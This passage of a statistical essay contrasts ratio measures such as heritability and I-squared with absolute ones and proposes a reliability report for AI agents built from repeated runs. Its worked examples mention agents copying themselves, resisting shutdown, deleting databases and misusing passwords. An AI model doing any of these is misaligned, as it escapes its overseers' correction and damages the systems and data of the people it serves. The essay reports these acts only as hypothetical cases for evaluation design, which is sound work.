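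Heritability and evolvability differ most for the traits closest to survival and reproduction. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025, *Evolvability*) reproduce figures in which the median heritability is 0.40 for body lengths and 0.02 for fitness. The median evolvability is 0.10 per cent for body lengths and 1.28 per cent for fitness. At those rates, a length would take 715 generations to double, and fitness would take 54. Fitness has plenty of genetic variation but even more variation from other sources, so biologists who looked only at heritability had wrongly concluded that it has little genetic variation.

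Hansen and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to the denominator. Traits with high additive variance also tend to have high environmental and other variance, so dividing by the total is like measuring with a "rubber scale" that stretches when the object is large. AI errors can behave similarly. On the science questions where models reasoned longest, both bias and variance were higher, so the variance share's denominator grew along with its numerator.

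Stevan Arnold defended heritability in his 2023 book *Evolutionary Quantitative Genetics*, arguing that mean-scaled genetic variances are correlated with trait averages, whereas heritabilities are not. Hansen, Holstad and colleagues (2024), in *On The Importance Of Scale In Evolutionary Quantitative Genetics*, replied that his result came from ignoring the units of measurement. Switching a trait from metres to millimetres multiplies its average by a thousand but leaves its mean-scaled genetic variance unchanged, so a correlation across traits measured in different units depends partly on the choice of units. They also thought Arnold had mistaken the purpose of mean scaling, which is to express change as a proportion of the average, not to remove every relation between average and variance.

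Mean scaling doesn't make weights and lengths directly comparable, though. If an animal keeps its shape as it grows, a 1 per cent increase in length makes it about 3 per cent heavier, so weight has about nine times the evolvability of length.

Variability can itself be a trait. Pig breeders, for example, want litters of evenly sized piglets. Here too, a small share can accompany a large absolute quantity. Hill and Mulder (2011), in *Genetic analysis of environmental variation*, report that environmental variance typically has a heritability under 10 per cent but a genetic standard deviation of at least 20 per cent of its mean. An animal one genetic standard deviation below the mean would therefore have about a fifth less environmental variance. A breeder who saw only the heritability might think it not worthwhile to select for consistency.

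### Remedies in medicine

Clinicians often report the intraclass correlation when they check whether a measurement is repeatable. *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults*, a study of magnetic brain stimulation, describes it as the variance between subjects divided by the total variance. The result therefore depends on who is in the study. Suppose a blood-pressure cuff has a measurement error with a standard deviation of 5 units. If the patients' true pressures have a standard deviation of 15, the correlation is $225/(225+25)$, or 0.9. If their true pressures have a standard deviation of 5, it falls to $25/(25+25)$, or 0.5.

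The usual remedy is to add the standard error of measurement, which *Three dimensional evaluation of posture in standing with the PosturePrint* calls an absolute index of reliability. With $r$ for the correlation and $\text{SD}$ for the standard deviation of all the readings, it is

$$\text{standard error of measurement} = \text{SD}\times\sqrt{1-r}.$$

For the cuff, this gives 5 units in both groups. A doctor can compare that with the change in blood pressure that would matter for a patient.

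Medical statisticians have argued over a closer relative of the variance share. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, and its authors usually report $I^2$, roughly the share of variation in the results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Write $\tau^2$ for the variance of the true effects and $\sigma^2$ for the typical sampling variance of a study. Then

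$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

As studies get larger, $\sigma^2$ shrinks and $I^2$ approaches 1, even if the true effects differ no more than before. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, demonstrated this by simulating more precise versions of 70 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after heart attacks. At up to 64 times the original precision, $I^2$ rose from 18.6 to 96.0 per cent, while the estimates of $\tau^2$ varied by chance between 0.008 and 0.028. The variance share similarly approaches 1 when squared bias shrinks faster than variance.

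In *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, Higgins and López-López (2025) call $I^2$, which Higgins helped invent, a relative measure. To describe how much the true effects differ, they recommend reporting their standard deviation, $\tau$, instead. They also suggest a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would plausibly fall. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 units on average and $\tau$ is 2, the interval is roughly 6 to 14 units, ignoring uncertainty in the two estimates. They still consider $I^2$ very valuable for measuring whether results agree after allowing for sampling error.

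These recommendations have had limited effect. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26 per cent of the meta-analyses reported the between-study variance or its square root.

### A report for AI systems

A tester who has run an AI model many times on each task could report six quantities, most of which researchers already use.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Status |
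|---|---|---|
| Total error | How far are outcomes from the target, on average? | Established |
| Squared bias and variance separately, with intervals | How much error repeats, and how much varies? | Partly established |
| Frequency of each outcome on each task | Where does the model fail, and in what ways? | Partly established |
| Rate and severity of named harmful outcomes | How often does it do something we especially want to prevent, and how bad is it? | Established |
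| Chance that all of $k$ runs succeed | Can a user rely on it repeatedly? | Established |
| Chance that two failed runs fail in the same way | Do its failures have anything in common? | Proposed |

Total error is accurate only if the targets are correct. If a model gives the correct answer in every run but the answer key is wrong, all of the measured error is bias, which can look like a faulty goal. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, including one that simulates airline customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of that benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

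For variance, Rabanser and colleagues have a measure called outcome consistency. They run each task five times, estimate its pass rate $p$, and average $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks. Expanding the square gives

$$(2p-1)^2 = 1-4p(1-p),$$

which is 1 minus four times the pass/fail variance. An outcome consistency of 0.6 therefore means an average variance of 0.1. Estimates from five runs make the variance look a fifth too small on average, for the same reason that estimates from 30 runs make it look a thirtieth too small.

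Their results give some support to the worry about inconsistency. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, which date from early 2024 to mid-2026. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and how well a model predicts its own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. However, a model that fails a task in every run gets a perfect outcome consistency of 1 on it. Total error should therefore be reported alongside the variance, because a weak model can look consistent.

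Both parts of the error, squared bias and variance, need intervals. One simple method is to draw a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping each task's runs together, and then recalculate both quantities. The tester repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results for each quantity. This accounts for the choice of tasks as well as the randomness of the runs. Rabanser and colleagues show error bars of one standard error on each side, which are about half as wide as a 95 per cent interval.

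The frequency of each outcome on each task is the most useful quantity for other researchers, because they can use it to recalculate the results for another mix of tasks or another scoring rule. It also shows how widely pass rates vary, so it can replace a prediction interval. Testers already calculate success rates for each task, so the main extra work is sorting failures by type.

### Harmful outcomes and repeated success

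A pass rate doesn't show whether a failed run left a typing error or deleted a customer's records. Rabanser and colleagues therefore list forbidden outcomes in advance, such as exposing personal data, and use a language model to look for them in each run. They weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and calculate risk as the rate of violations multiplied by their average severity.

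That product can also be the same for agents with different kinds of violations. An agent with low-severity violations in 4 per cent of its runs has a risk of $0.04\times0.25=0.01$, as does an agent with high-severity violations in 1 per cent of its runs. Most operators would want to know which they had, so the rate and the severity should appear separately. Rabanser and colleagues report them separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't offset a rare disaster.

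A rate also needs a clear denominator. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that incident counts can't be converted to rates without a record of how much the system was used, for example in task-hours or tool calls. This matters when comparing short and long tasks. An agent that makes a dangerous mistake once per 10,000 actions will make one in about 0.1 per cent of ten-action runs and 2 per cent of 200-action runs, although its rate per action is the same.

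The chance that $k$ runs of a task all succeed is the average of $p_i^k$ over tasks, where $p_i$ is the pass rate on task $i$. Researchers write this as pass^k, to distinguish it from pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. The model that always passes the same half of its tests has a pass^3 and a pass@3 of 0.5. The model that passes every test half the time has a pass^3 of 0.125 and a pass@3 of 0.875. The second model is better if a user can check the answers and keep the best, and much worse if every attempt has to work.

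*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends many of the same quantities, including success across repeated runs, recurring failures, and the frequency and severity of errors. It keeps them separate instead of combining them into one score, and recommends that firms set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Absolute quantities make this practical because a bank can decide in advance that an agent may send a payment to the wrong account at most once in 100,000 transfers, but it would have no obvious way to choose a maximum variance share.

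### The chance of a repeated failure

None of the twelve metrics in Rabanser and colleagues measures whether a model's failures resemble one another. The closest compare the actions taken in different runs, whether or not the runs succeed. A simple measure is the chance that two failed runs of the same task fail in the same way. If wrong outcome $j$ has probability $q_j$, then

$$\text{repeat chance} = \frac{\sum_j q_j^2}{\big(\sum_j q_j\big)^2}.$$

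The numerator is the probability that two runs produce the same wrong outcome, and the denominator is the probability that both fail. Ecologists use the same calculation, called Simpson's index, to find the chance that two animals picked at random belong to the same species.

Suppose a coding agent succeeds in 70 per cent of its runs, deletes a file in 20 per cent and breaks a login page in 10 per cent. The repeat chance, meaning the chance that two failed runs have the same fault, is $(0.2^2+0.1^2)/0.3^2$, or about 0.56. The repeat chance would be 1 if every failure deleted the file, and 0.1 if the failures were spread evenly over ten faults. For a whole task set, we can divide the sum of the tasks' numerators by the sum of their denominators.

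This is a ratio as well, and it leaves out how often the model fails. It is useful because it isolates something that the variance share mixes with the failure rate. For single-letter answers under the Brier score, write $q$ for the failure rate on a question and $D$ for the repeat chance. The error is $2q$ and the squared bias is $q^2 + \sum_j q_j^2 = q^2(1+D)$, so

$$\text{variance share} = 1-\frac{q(1+D)}{2}.$$

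When $q$ is small, the share is close to 1 whatever the value of $D$. This is why the share was nearly the same for the agent that copied itself in one run out of 1,000 and the agent that made various harmless mistakes, even though the first agent's repeat chance is 1 and the second's is close to 0.

The repeat chance also affects how far we can trust an answer because two runs agree on it. Suppose we accept an answer only when two runs agree, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time. Both runs are right with probability 0.49. If all its wrong answers are the same, a repeat chance of 1, both runs are wrong and agree with probability 0.09, so about 16 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. With a repeat chance of 0.1, that share falls to about 2 per cent. Pan and colleagues warn of a related problem in teams of agents, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model often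 failed together. Multiplying the agents' failure rates would then make the team look much safer than it is.

To estimate the repeat chance, a tester should calculate the share of failed-run pairs in which both runs fail the same way. If three failed runs delete a file and a fourth breaks the login page, three of the six pairs match, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed frequencies into the formula would give 0.625. That method overestimates the repeat chance on average because it also pairs each run with itself.

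The measured chance that a model repeats the same kind of failure depends on how finely testers sort failures. Two ways of resisting shutdown could count as one kind of failure or as two, so testers should choose the categories before they see the results. A high repeat chance identifies failures worth investigating with the more direct tests of goal pursuit, but it doesn't prove that the model has a goal.

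### Two models compared

Suppose model A has an error of 0.20 and a variance share of 0.5, and model B has an error of 0.002 and a variance share of 0.95. B's variance is $0.95\times0.002=0.0019$, about one-fiftieth of A's 0.10, yet B would rank as less coherent by variance share alone.

To fill in the rest of the report, we need to know how the failures are distributed. Suppose A fails half its runs on 40 per cent of tasks, B fails one run in twenty on 4 per cent of tasks, and neither fails on its remaining tasks. These figures give exactly the errors and shares above.

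Suppose also that one in 1,000 of A's failures deletes a database and the rest are spread evenly over four harmless faults. On half the tasks that B sometimes fails, every failure deletes a database, and on the other half, every failure comes from running out of time.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance share | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Squared bias | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
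| Variance | 0.10 | 0.0019 |
| Chance that ten runs of a task all succeed | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Databases deleted per 10,000 runs | 2 | 10 |
| Repeat chance | 0.25 | 1 |

B is far more reliable, but it deletes five times as many databases. Someone who replaced the variance share with total error would pick B and might regret it. B also fails in the same way each time it fails a given task, even though its variance share is close to 1.

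B's deletions may be easy to prevent because they are confined to 2 per cent of tasks. Reporting the frequency for each task would help an operator find those tasks and remove the agent's permission to delete anything in them. A's two deletions per 10,000 runs are scattered over many tasks, so they would be harder to prevent that way.

### How many runs are enough

Harmful outcomes are often rare, and a short test can easily miss them. If an agent does something harmful in a fraction $r$ of its runs, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent runs is $(1-r)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, we set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for $r$:

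$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an agent does no harm in 30 runs, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful runs is 9.5 per cent. An agent that does harm in nearly one run out of ten could pass such a test without an incident. For longer tests with no incidents, the limit is close to $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs.

| Runs with no harmful act | Upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence |
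|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Hägele and colleagues found that 30 runs per question were enough for stable estimates of bias and variance. That number is reasonable for averages over hundreds of questions but far too small to rule out a rare act on a particular task. If such an act could cause serious damage, even 3,000 runs without it may not be reassuring, and at an hour per run they would take 3,000 hours of agent time.

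Testers can pool runs from different tasks, but the limit then applies to the average rate over those tasks. With 30 clean runs on each of 100 tasks, the average rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. The rate on one of the tasks could still be 5 per cent, because 30 runs at that rate have a 21 per cent chance of all being clean. In our example, model B would delete three databases on average in 3,000 runs, with about a 5 per cent chance of deleting none.

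Estimating the repeat chance takes even more data, because it requires at least two failures on the same task. If an agent fails a task once in 1,000 runs, a tester has to run it about 2,000 times on average to see two failures, and one pair is hardly enough for an estimate. Describing each rare failure in full may be more informative than calculating anything.

Engineers can find rare failures with less testing by making the conditions harsher. Pan and colleagues suggest adapting this to AI with adversarial inputs and deliberately injected errors. If testers suspect that an agent misuses passwords, they can leave one in every run instead of waiting for the agent to come across one. They will learn much sooner whether the agent misuses it. But the rate they measure applies only when a password is present, so they also need to know how often one is present in ordinary use.

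### What ratios are still good for

Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio so that they could compare models with very different error rates, and absolute quantities do make some comparisons harder. A variance of 0.1 is large for a pass/fail task, where the maximum is 0.25, but negligible under cross-entropy with single-letter answers, where one wrong letter has an error of about 27.6. Averaging the two variances would be meaningless. Higgins and Simon Thompson introduced $I^2$ for a similar reason, because the size of the between-study variance depends on the scale of measurement.

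One solution is to divide the variance by its maximum, as outcome consistency in effect does. This works well for pass/fail tasks, but not for cross-entropy, where the maximum depends on the tiny constant that researchers add to avoid infinite values. Reporting each kind of task separately in its own units is safer, although the results will be longer and harder to summarize in a headline.

Absolute quantities can also be hard to estimate or interpret. In *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I2 in Meta‐Analysis*, Ferreira, Câmara and colleagues (2026) favour $\tau$ over $I^2$ for judging how much treatment effects differ. But they caution that estimates of $\tau$ are unstable when there are few studies, and that a value on a logarithmic scale means little to most doctors. They suggest comparing $\tau$ with the smallest difference that would matter to a patient. For an AI system, the equivalent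 might be how much one more failure per 1,000 runs would matter.

Researchers can still publish the variance share. If they report total error beside it, for the same tasks and scoring rule, readers can multiply the two to get the variance, then subtract the variance from the total error to get the squared bias. The share is also convenient for predicting how much averaging independent runs would help.
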